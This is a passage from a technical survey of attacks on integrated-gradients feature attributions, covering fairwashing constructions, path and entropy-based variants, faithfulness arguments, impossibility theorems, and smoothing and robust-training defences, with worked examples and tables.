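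Two lending models could therefore agree on every real applicant and still have very different IG attributions. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the models are different functions, even though testing them on real applications wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Any target with the right total and zeros

Someone who can alter the model between the data points can make IG return any target attribution $T$ that sums to the fixed total and is zero for every feature at its baseline value.

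1. For every feature that differs from its baseline value, set $c_i = (T_i - \mathrm{IG}_i(x))/(x_i - x'_i)$. For the others, set $c_i = 0$.
2. Then $\langle c, x - x'\rangle = \sum_i (T_i - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)) = 0$, because both sets of attributions have the same total. The brackets denote the dot product, so $c$ is at right angles to the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Choose a smooth function $\chi$ that is 1 on this line and fades to 0 within a distance $r$ of it. Define the new model as $G(y) = F(y) + \chi(y)\,\langle c, y - x'\rangle$.
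4. At every point on the line, $y - x'$ is a multiple of $x - x'$, so the added term is zero. The scores at the input and the baseline are therefore the same as before.
5. The gradient on the line does change, from $\nabla F$ to $\nabla F + c$. (The slope of $\chi$ contributes nothing there, because it is multiplied by zero.) The attribution of feature $i$ becomes $\mathrm{IG}_i(x) + (x_i - x'_i)\,c_i = T_i$.
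6. In a finite data set, any point that is not on the line is some positive distance away from it. If $r$ is smaller than all these distances, $G$ and $F$ give the same output on the whole data set.

For example, let $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with a zero baseline, and let the target at $(1,1)$ be $(5,-3)$. Then $c = (4,-4)$ and

$$G(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 4(x_1 - x_2)\,\chi ,$$

where $\chi$ is 1 if the two features differ by at most 0.01 and falls linearly to 0 at a difference of 0.02. (The corners in this $\chi$ are not on the line, so they do no harm.)

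| Input | Score under $F$ | Score under $G$ | IG under $F$ | IG under $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | (5, −3) |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 1.1 | 1.1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 1.1 | 1.1 | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.4) |
| (1, 0.99) | 1.99 | 2.03 | (1, 0.99) | (5, −2.97) |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) |

The two scores differ by at most 0.04 at any input, and making the strip ten times narrower would reduce this to 0.004. In general, the difference is at most $r$ times the length of $c$. An auditor who compared the outputs at every input but allowed for small differences would not detect the change. Recomputing IG at nearby inputs is a better test, since in this example the attributions return to normal at $(1, 0.9)$.

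The same construction can set the attributions of every input in a finite data set at once, provided no two inputs lie in the same direction from the baseline. Each altered region must then start slightly away from the shared baseline, with a larger $c$ to compensate for the part of the line left unaltered. The construction also works if the model's score must stay the same on the entire data manifold, the thin region of input space where real data lie, as long as part of the line runs outside the manifold. The alteration can then be confined to that part. Agreement on the data therefore does not rule out such a model, though this does not show that ordinary training would ever produce one.

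### Gradients that point off the data manifold

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a related theorem about the gradient at the data points. When the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ of dimension $d$ in an input space of dimension $D$, the model's scores on $S$ determine how fast it changes along $S$, but not in the $D - d$ directions at right angles to it. Anders and colleagues show that any smooth score on $S$ can be extended to the whole input space with freely chosen derivatives in those directions.

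They conclude that for every classifier there is another with identical scores on $S$ whose explanation is close to any chosen target. The mean squared difference between the two is at most $d/D$. The theorem assumes that

- the data lie exactly on $S$, and $d$ is much smaller than $D$;
- the original model's derivatives are bounded, and one may rescale explanations so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in size;
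- the explanation method is the plain gradient, gradient times input (with nonzero input values in the off-surface coordinates), or one version of layer-wise relevance propagation for ReLU networks.

The bound can be weak. Anders and colleagues use images of 784 pixels and approximate the surface near each image by a 30-dimensional plane, which gives $d/D \approx 0.038$. If the target is 0.5 in 5% of the pixels and zero elsewhere, an explanation that is zero everywhere has a mean squared difference of only 0.0125 from it. That explanation would satisfy the bound even though it looks nothing like the target.

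The theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients, which also uses gradients at points off the surface. When part of the interpolation line leaves the surface, the construction with $c$ matches the target exactly. When the whole line stays on the surface, only the part of the gradient that points off the surface can be changed.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this situation with a lender whose score is 0.9 times gender (coded as 1 or −1) plus 0.1 times income. The lender then includes a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, so it can add $1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score without changing any applicant's result. For a man with a rescaled income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, this changes the IG attributions for gender, income and taxes, computed with a zero baseline, from $(0.9,\ 0.05,\ 0)$ to $(0.9,\ 200.05,\ -200)$. Both sets add up to 0.95.

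The added term doesn't involve gender, so gender's signed attribution is still 0.9. Gender seems to disappear in Anders and colleagues' charts because they rescale the absolute values to sum to one, and on that scale its share in this example falls from 95% to 0.2%. To reduce the signed attribution, the lender would need another feature that depends on gender in the data.

Anders and colleagues also altered image classifiers so that their explanations, including IG, took the shape of the number 42. The resulting explanations had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where the maximum is 1. The networks altered for IG lost at most 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but 0.85 points on CIFAR-10, so their outputs on CIFAR-10 were only roughly the same as before.

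### Projecting the explanation onto the manifold

To repair this, Anders and colleagues discard the part of the gradient that points off the surface. If two models agree on $S$, the remaining part is the same for both. In the lending example, this projection removes the added term.

For IG, one would have to project each gradient along the line onto the surface at the point where it is computed. Those points are often off the surface, so Anders and colleagues use the projection at the input for every gradient. They report that this makes explanations more robust in practice, but their proof for IG requires the whole line, including the baseline, to lie on the surface.

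Projecting the gradient can give misleading attributions when the data lie on a curved surface. Suppose all data lie on the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$ and the model is $x_1 + x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Both points are on the parabola, but the straight line between them is not. At the input, the parabola has the direction $(1,2)$, and projecting the gradient $(1,1)$ onto it gives the attributions $(0.6, 1.2)$. These add up to 1.8 instead of 2, so completeness no longer holds. Changing the model around the middle of the line, away from the parabola, can make the average gradient $(6,-4)$ while all the data keep their scores. The projected attributions then become $(-0.4, -0.8)$, so both features appear to lower the score.

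In experiments on image classifiers, the projected explanations of the original and altered models looked very similar. They also changed less than ordinary explanations when Anders and colleagues altered a model specifically to change them. The main difficulty is finding the surface. For CIFAR-10, the nearest photographs in the data set were too different from each other to define it, so the researchers trained autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild images). The procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

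### Paths that stay near the data

Another approach bends the path so that it passes through realistic images. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) train an autoencoder that turns short codes into images. They look for the shortest path from baseline to input among the images it can produce, and integrate the gradients along that path.

They tested Manifold IG on photographs of pets and flowers with three classifiers. An attacker had altered each photograph so that its IG heatmap resembled that of another photograph. On a similarity scale that goes up to 1, the IG heatmaps before and after the attack scored between 0.35 and 0.48, while the Manifold IG heatmaps scored between 0.71 and 0.91.

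However, the attack targeted IG's straight path, not Manifold IG's curved one. The results show that a perturbation designed for one path has much less effect on another, but they don't measure how well Manifold IG would withstand an attack designed for it. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target it. They also trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructed images instead of the originals, and the autoencoder may remove much of the perturbation before the explanation is computed. Some of the robustness may therefore come from cleaning the input rather than from the path.

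Keeping the path on the manifold is also not enough by itself. In the lending example, every point on the line satisfies the tax rule, but the lender could still give income and taxes attributions of about 200 and −200. Combining a path on the manifold with a projection at every point would prevent this and preserve completeness, but it would require a good estimate of the manifold along the whole path.

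Kavak and Wachinger found no consistent benefit from realistic paths in ordinary use. When they replaced curved paths from two image-generating models with straight lines between the same endpoints, the explanations were as good or better across three data sets and two classifiers. Of the 15 methods compared, averaging straight-line IG over 16 random-noise baselines did best overall, ranking first on seven of nine measures. Those measures cover how well explanations match the model and the object in the picture, not how well they resist attack.

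### Paths that avoid steep gradients

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, use the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step they move only the features with the smallest partial derivatives, typically the lowest 10%, towards their final values. Steep, irrelevant gradients are then less likely to build up.

In one test, Kapishnikov and colleagues used closed paths through ImageNet photographs and random points. The attributions on a closed path add up to zero, but by the area formula individual attributions can be nonzero. The researchers argue that each should be zero, because reversing the path flips the sign of every attribution. Over 10,000 random paths, the mean squared attribution was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower for Guided IG than for IG.

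Kapishnikov and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and the choice of which feature to move next creates a new weakness. Consider the smooth model

$$F(x) = x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$$

with a zero baseline, and move one feature at a time. The first feature always moves first, because its partial derivative is zero. After that, the partial derivatives for $x_2$ and $x_3$ are $1 + x_1$ and 2, so the order depends on whether $x_1$ is below or above 1.

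| Input | Score | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 1, 1) | 4.99 | (0.50, 2.00, 2.50) | (0, 1.99, 3.00) |
| (1.01, 1, 0.9933) | 4.99 | (0.51, 2.00, 2.48) | (0, 3.00, 1.99) |

This small change in the input hardly affects the IG attributions, but it nearly swaps the Guided IG attributions of the second and third features. Unlike IG attributions, Guided IG attributions can therefore change abruptly even when the model is smooth.

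Kapishnikov and colleagues also describe a version of Guided IG that forces the path to return to the straight line at regular points, called anchors, to keep it from straying too far. On 165 retinal photographs, Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 anchors for highlighting the areas that people had marked, compared with 0.833 for IG. Anchors should also limit the jumps, since each choice then affects only a short section of the path.

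Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, look for the path on which the score changes as little as possible in total. They claim that the absolute values of the attributions add up to the absolute change in score on such a path and on no other. If so, positive and negative attributions could not cancel, and attacks could not create huge attributions of opposite sign.

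The linear model $5x_1 - 4x_2$ is a counterexample to this claim. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight line, so no path has a smaller total change in score. The attributions are $(5,-4)$ on every path, and their absolute values add up to 9, not 1. Changing the path cannot remove a negative attribution when a feature really lowers the model's score.

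For images, Salek and Enguehard only approximate these paths, by starting from the straight line and pushing it away from steep gradients. Their printed formula has the wrong sign and would pull the path towards steep gradients. They evaluated the method on an artificial data set with varying amounts of noise and on photographs from which they removed the pixels ranked as important. Neither experiment involved an attack on the explanation.

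### Sharing out the output differently

Myana and colleagues keep the straight line in Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG), published in November 2026, but change how the features share the output. At each step they take the change in the score and divide it among the features according to the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}} ,$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting, usually 3. The larger $\tau$ is, the more equal the shares. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the attributions still have the right total.

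This limits how much an attack can change the attributions. In the kink example, $9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2)$, ERIG gives $(1.00, 0.05)$ at $(1.01, 1)$ and $(0.05, 1.00)$ at $(1, 1.01)$. The two features still swap attributions, but each attribution changes by 0.95, compared with 9.05 for IG.

The drawback is that ERIG assigns attribution to features the model doesn't use. For a model with two features and the score $F(x) = x_1$, the weights with $\tau = 3$ are 0.58 and 0.42, so at the input $(1,1)$ the unused second feature gets 42% of the output. ERIG also hides the sign of an effect. In the kink example, a feature that lowers the score gets a positive attribution.

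Unlike the other path papers, Myana and colleagues' paper includes attacks designed against the new method. The attacker could change each input value by up to 0.1 and tried to move the explanation as far as possible from the original without changing the predicted class. The table shows the median, across images, of the largest change found, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the explanation and the perturbation.

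| Network | IG, absolute | ERIG, absolute | IG, relative | ERIG, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 2.04 | 0.00013 | 117 | 1.0 |
| EfficientNet | 1.27 | 0.00090 | 65 | 14 |
| MobileNetV4 | 1.76 | 0.00091 | 41 | 11 |
| ViT-Base | 1.29 | 0.00032 | 52 | 4.4 |
| EVA-02 | 1.17 | 0.00023 | 66 | 4.1 |
| DeiT3 | 1.39 | 0.00014 | 78 | 1.9 |

In absolute terms, ERIG is between 1,400 and 16,000 times as stable as IG, but this is partly because its attributions are much smaller. IG can have large positive and negative attributions that cancel, while ERIG spreads the output over more than 100,000 values. In relative terms, which give a fairer comparison, ERIG is from about 4 to more than 100 times as stable.

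Even the relative figures somewhat overstate ERIG's robustness, because its heatmaps contain a nearly constant background. This background makes the explanation larger but doesn't change under attack, so the relative change is smaller than the change in the visible pattern. In the extreme case, an explanation that gave every pixel an equal share would hardly change under attack, but it would be useless. ERIG's heatmaps do contain information, since on ResNet101 they overlap with the outlines of objects about twice as well as IG's do, scoring 0.16 against 0.08.

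## When a changed explanation is also a false one

We can call a manipulated explanation false only if we know what a true one would describe. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about explaining models that process text, says explanations should reflect "the true reasoning process of the model". A network has no separate record of its reasoning, so this phrase needs a definition. It could mean how much each feature contributed to the score relative to a baseline, how the score responds to small changes in the input, or what each neuron computed. An explanation can be correct under one of these definitions and wrong under another.

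### What IG can be right or wrong about

IG does not describe the internal computation at all. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At the input $(3,1)$, the neuron that processes $x_1$ has the value 3 in $f$ and 2 in $g$. But the two networks have the same output at every input (here it is 1), so by implementation invariance they also have the same IG attributions, which are $(1.5, -0.5)$ with a zero baseline. Someone who wants to know about the internals might prefer a method that is not implementation invariant, such as DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that IG does not address "the logic employed by the network". Since IG attributions don't show the internal computation, an attack on IG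 cannot hide it.

IG measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline. Once the model, input and baseline are fixed, the formula has one answer, so IG at a manipulated input is by definition the right answer for that input. But there are other reasonable definitions of a contribution. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $(1,0)$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which moves one feature at a time from the baseline to the input and averages the resulting changes in output over every order, gives $(½, ½)$. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

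Even in this small example, the attribution of zero for $x_2$ could mislead a reader into thinking that the score would stay the same without $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

### From the same output to a false explanation

The case against a manipulated explanation usually rests on an argument like this:

1. The model gives the same output for two nearly identical inputs.
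2. If so, its reasoning was the same for both.
3. A true explanation depends only on the model's reasoning.
4. The two explanations differ.
5. Therefore at least one of them is false.

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion does not show that the manipulated explanation is the false one. The second premise is the weakest. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* lists it among the assumptions behind common tests of faithfulness, along with a related assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that related assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. IG passes this test when the models agree on every possible input, but it can fail when they agree only on real data.

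The second premise is false if the inputs don't have to be close. The model $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ gives the score 4 at both $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. With a zero baseline, the attributions are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ respectively, and both are correct because each feature adds its own value to the score.

The premise that nearby inputs with the same score should have similar explanations works well in a linear model, where the change in each attribution depends only on the change in that input and its weight. It fails for the function $9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2)$, which has the same score at $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.005 adds 0.025 to the score at the first input and subtracts 0.02 at the second. Because the model responds differently at the two inputs, the same explanation of its local behaviour would be wrong for at least one of them.

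Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their own attacks change saliency maps without making them false. A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the original input and, after the perturbation, at the new one. They conclude that the method is not broken and that the interpretation is fragile because the network itself is fragile.

This reply works for plain gradients but only partly for IG. The exact attack on the first layer changes the displacement but not the gradients, so the network is no more fragile at one input than at the other. When IG changes because the score bends somewhere between the baseline and the input, the network is indeed fragile, but in a region the reader may never have asked about.

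### Explanations that follow a symmetry

Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a standard under which some explanations have to change. If a transformation of the input never affects the model's output, the heatmap should undergo the same transformation. When a T-shirt moves two pixels to the right, its heatmap should too. They score a method by taking the cosine similarity between the transformed input's heatmap and the original heatmap after the same transformation. A method that meets the standard has an average score of 1 over all the transformations.

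IG scores 1 for $x_1 + x_2$ because swapping the features also swaps their attributions. An explanation that stayed at $(3,1)$ after the swap would have a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the correct explanation, $(1,3)$.

IG with a zero baseline scored about 1 on two networks that ignore the order of their inputs, one for molecules and one for three-dimensional point clouds, as expected from the proof for rearranged features. Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, scored lower on both.

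The results are worse when the symmetry is only approximate. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested an image classifier whose design favours giving the same output when an image is rotated by quarter turns or reflected, although training can weaken this tendency. On photographs from the CINIC-10 dataset, IG scored 0.87, DeepLIFT 0.85 and Gradient SHAP 0.81. The score is defined as an average over eight transformations, including the one that leaves the image unchanged, which always scores 1. Without it, IG's average would be about 0.85.

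In the same family of classifiers, the outputs stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their symmetry. This can happen because a function with very small values can still have a steep slope. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a model changes its score by at most 0.001 but its gradient by up to 1. The symmetry score can therefore be lower even when IG describes the network correctly.

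The standard works for shifted images, shifted heartbeat recordings and reordered atoms. Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tabular data, which lacks the structure their definitions need. In a loan application, for instance, income and debt are not interchangeable.

The standard that attributions should transform in the same way as the input also works poorly for transformations that mix features, such as the rotations in the algebraic attacks. Suppose $F(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ with a zero baseline. At $(1,0)$ the attributions are $(1,0)$. Rotating the input by 30 degrees gives $(0.87, 0.50)$, and the score is still 1. The attributions would also have to rotate to $(0.87, 0.50)$, but these add up to 1.37 rather than 1, so no method that satisfies completeness can return them. IG returns $(0.75, 0.25)$.

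A high symmetry score does not imply stability either. The function $9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2)$ is symmetric in its two features, so the abrupt swap of its attributions receives a symmetry score of 1. On 1,000 heartbeat recordings, the correlation between IG's symmetry score and its sensitivity to small perturbations was −0.62, so each accounts for less than 40% of the variation in the other.

### Questions that attributions cannot settle

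Many readers want to know how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that IG cannot reliably answer such questions for a broad class of models.

Suppose a reader looks only at the attributions and decides whether a small increase in one feature raises or lowers the score. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer when the increase raises the score, and $q$ the probability when it lowers the score, each for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem implies

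$$p + q \le 1 .$$

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "raises" achieves 1 + 0. No way of reading the attributions does better than guessing in this sense. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness, and in a model that adds up one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP both qualify.
- The feature's baseline value lies outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about.
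- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

We can see why the theorem holds from models with one feature. In the table, the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and each score is linear between the listed points. By completeness, the attribution is the score at 2 minus the score at 0.

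| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1.5 | Score at 2 | Score at 2.5 | IG | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Raises the score |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Lowers the score |
| C | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −3 | Raises the score |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | Raises the score |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond to a small increase in opposite ways. Models A, C and D are identical between 1.5 and 2.5, yet their attributions are 2, −3 and 0. Model D shows that a feature can have an effect even when its attribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues found a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

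IG satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what a reader can infer from the result. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### How much of this applies to ordinary networks

A worst case over all models may have little bearing on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the average over a simple family, $F(x) = ax^n - x$ at the input 1, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of $x^n$ over the baselines lies between ½ and 1.

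As printed, the result does not hold for every such baseline. With $n = 2$ and the single baseline 0.8, the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ only when $a$ is between 0.50 and 0.56, about 2% of the time. The result holds if the baselines also average to zero, but a single baseline cannot meet both conditions. With the usual zero baseline and $n = 2$, the signs differ 15% of the time.

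Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved individual features by up to 10% of their range to see how the model's score responded, then tested whether the attributions could predict the response. In almost every case, IG and SHAP predicted it about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

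Part of IG's poor result may come from the test's assumption that a high attribution means increasing the feature raises the score. IG multiplies the average gradient by the displacement from the baseline, which is negative when a feature is below its baseline value. For the linear model $F(x) = x$ with baseline 0 and input −1, the attribution is −1, although increasing $x$ raises the score. Dividing by the displacement would fix this. The sign problem may also explain why a baseline at the average of the data did worse than one at the minimum, where no displacement is negative. But IG was often close to guessing with the minimum baseline too, so the sign cannot be the whole explanation.

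The theorem does not apply to some questions. In a linear model, a feature's attribution divided by its displacement is exactly its weight. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer wherever it exists, but IG still has no guarantee. In a model that adds up one-feature functions, IG correctly gives the effect of resetting a feature to its baseline value, as it does for all four models in the table.

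One can also query the model directly. Running it once more with 5,000 dollars added to an applicant's income shows whether the extra income would help. Checking combinations of features is harder. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to check whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, if the model's slope never exceeds 1. That many runs would detect over 90% of the sensitive models with no false alarms, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

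### Advice that has to change abruptly

Stability can conflict with usefulness. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) considers two requirements for attributions. They must provide recourse, which means that whenever a change within a person's power would get them the result they want, the attributions point in the direction of such a change. They must also be robust, which here means that they vary continuously with the input. The paper proves that, for any reasonable definition of a good result, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

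A model as simple as $F(x) = x^2$ is enough for an example. Suppose a person wants to raise the score $F(x)$ by 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2.

1. If $x$ is below −0.75, only a decrease works, so the attribution must be negative.
2. If $x$ is above 0.75, only an increase works, so the attribution must be positive.
3. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75.
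4. At that point both directions would work, but an attribution of zero points in neither.

For IG, Fokkema and colleagues use the model $e^{-x^2}$ with a zero baseline and a person who wants to lower the score. The attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. At $x = 1.5$ it is −0.89, which seems to mean the person should move left, towards the score's peak at 0. Dividing by the displacement again solves this part of the problem, since the average gradient of −0.60 correctly shows that the score falls as $x$ rises. At $x = 0$, however, both the attribution and the average gradient are zero, even though moving either way would lower the score.

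The same problem occurs in their example of a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, IG gave every pixel an attribution of zero, although a darker background could have made the picture acceptable.

Fokkema and colleagues describe IG as always continuous, which is true for smooth models but not for every ReLU network. IG explanations can therefore change abruptly on some ReLU networks, but this doesn't make them any more useful for recourse.

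The conflict does not arise in every model. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, as they do when a lender applies a cut-off to a linear score, the direction to the nearest acceptable input works and changes continuously with the input. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing several directions instead of one. They argue that when a choice is unavoidable, recourse should come before robustness. Two similar applicants may then rightly receive very different advice, so an abrupt change is not in itself evidence that an explanation is false.

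### Where "false" and "misleading" apply

Read as a statement about contributions relative to a baseline, an IG explanation is false if its attributions do not follow from the stated model, input and baseline. This happens when someone edits the attributions, when the software uses too few steps, or when someone attaches the heatmap of a perturbed photograph to the original. In the last case, the two photographs look the same, so a reader could not notice the mismatch.

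An explanation with correct numbers can still mislead a reader who applies it to a whole neighbourhood of inputs. For $9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2)$, the attributions at $(1.01, 1)$ are $(5.05, -4)$. A reader might conclude that the first feature raises the score for inputs like this one, but it lowers the score at $(1, 1.01)$. The original explanation is as misleading here as the manipulated one, since each describes only one side of the kink at $x_1 = x_2$.

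In other cases the attacker has found a rare exception. One example is the version of $x_1 + x_2$ altered in a narrow strip. Moving the input from $(1.015, 0.985)$ to $(1,1)$ keeps the score at 2 but changes the attributions from $(1.015, 0.985)$ to $(5,-3)$. About four fifths of the inputs within 0.1 of $(1,1)$ in each feature lie outside the strip and have attributions equal to their feature values. The original explanation therefore describes most of this neighbourhood well and the manipulated one does not, although both are correct for their own inputs.

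A reader may also take the heatmap as information about the world. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses one to decide where to take a biopsy. Two scans of the same tissue could look identical and both be classed as malignant, while their heatmaps highlight different places. Both heatmaps may describe the network correctly, but the tumour is in the same place in both scans. To use either heatmap for a biopsy, the doctor needs separate evidence that highlighted regions tend to contain disease. There is some evidence of this kind for the retinal screening tool in Navarre, but it comes from ordinary photographs and does not apply to a photograph altered to move the circles.

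## Smoothing, training and guarantees that limit the change

Most defences against small perturbations are designed to make the average gradient $\bar G$ change more slowly as the input moves, by modifying either the explanation software or the network. Others leave the network unchanged and calculate how far its explanations could move. Null-space shifts need separate treatment because they don't change $\bar G$.

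### Smoothing the explanation

The bound in Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature theorem is proportional to $\beta$, which sets how sharply the softplus function bends. This suggested a defence called β-smoothing, in which the network still makes its prediction with ReLU, but the software replaces every ReLU with softplus when it computes the explanation. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well in their experiments.

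SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same gradient for a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$. The neuron's gradient is $w$ when $w\cdot x$ is positive and zero otherwise, so averaging over noise gives $w$ times the probability that the noisy value is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which is close to a normal one, this probability is exactly the slope of a softplus function. When $w$ has length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ means more noise. The proof covers only one layer, but the two methods also give similar heatmaps for deeper networks.

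The table shows the effect on the function $9\max(x_1,x_2) - 4(x_1+x_2)$ with a zero baseline. We smooth it by writing $\max(x_1,x_2)$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and replacing the ReLU. The last row gives IG averaged over normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature.

| Explanation | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (5.05, −4) | (−4, 5.05) | 1.05 |
| IG with softplus, β = 100 | (1.60, −0.58) | (−0.58, 1.60) | 1.02 |
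| IG with softplus, β = 1 | (0.52, 0.49) | (0.49, 0.52) | 1.01 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | (1.01, 0.50) | (0.50, 1.01) | 1.51 |

With $\beta = 1$, each attribution changes by 0.03 instead of 9.05. However, the attributions no longer add up to the real score of 1.05, because they describe the smoothed model.

In a deep network, the smoothed model can be very different from the original. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50. Its accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Users of β-smoothing would not notice such a drop, since the original network still makes the predictions, but their heatmaps would explain a network that cannot tell the classes apart. A vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 67%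 to 59%.

When Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated an image without taking smoothing into account, lowering $\beta$ restored the original explanation. They also tested attacks that targeted the smoothed explanation directly. With $\beta = 0.8$, these attacks matched their targets less closely than attacks on unsmoothed explanations did for all six explanation methods tested, including IG, and the changes to the images were as visible or slightly more so. They attacked SmoothGrad only for the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, where it was about as robust as $\beta$-smoothing.

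SmoothGrad takes more computation than β-smoothing because it typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. With 50 steps per copy, IG with SmoothGrad would take 500 to 2,500 gradient evaluations, compared with 50 for IG with β-smoothing.

### Training for stable attributions

Smoothing changes only the explanation, whereas training can change the network that needs explaining. Chen and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong a prediction is:

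$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde x} \big\lVert \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to \tilde x) \big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\tilde x$ ranges over the inputs within the budget, and $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to \tilde x)$ attributes to each feature a share of the change in the loss from $x$ to $\tilde x$. The penalty sums the absolute values of these attributions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

If the penalty summed the signed attributions instead, completeness would reduce it to $\ell(\tilde x) - \ell(x)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the whole objective would then be the worst loss within the budget, as in ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore gives some control over explanations, but it allows large positive and negative attributions to cancel. A second version of the method, IG-SUM-NORM, penalises both the worst loss and the absolute attributions.

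Chen and colleagues tested the trained networks with Ghorbani's attack on IG. The overlap in the table is the share of the 100 most important pixels (1,000 for Flower) that were still among the most important after the attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: adversarial | Accuracy: IG-SUM-NORM | Overlap: standard | Overlap: adversarial | Overlap: IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
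| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 46.6% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Flower | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 8.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% |

On Flower, most of the gain came from adversarial training alone. Training also did not reduce the penalty very far. In the version with only the IG penalty, the penalty was still between 10 and 20 at the end of training on MNIST, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives in the calculation make training unstable in deep networks.

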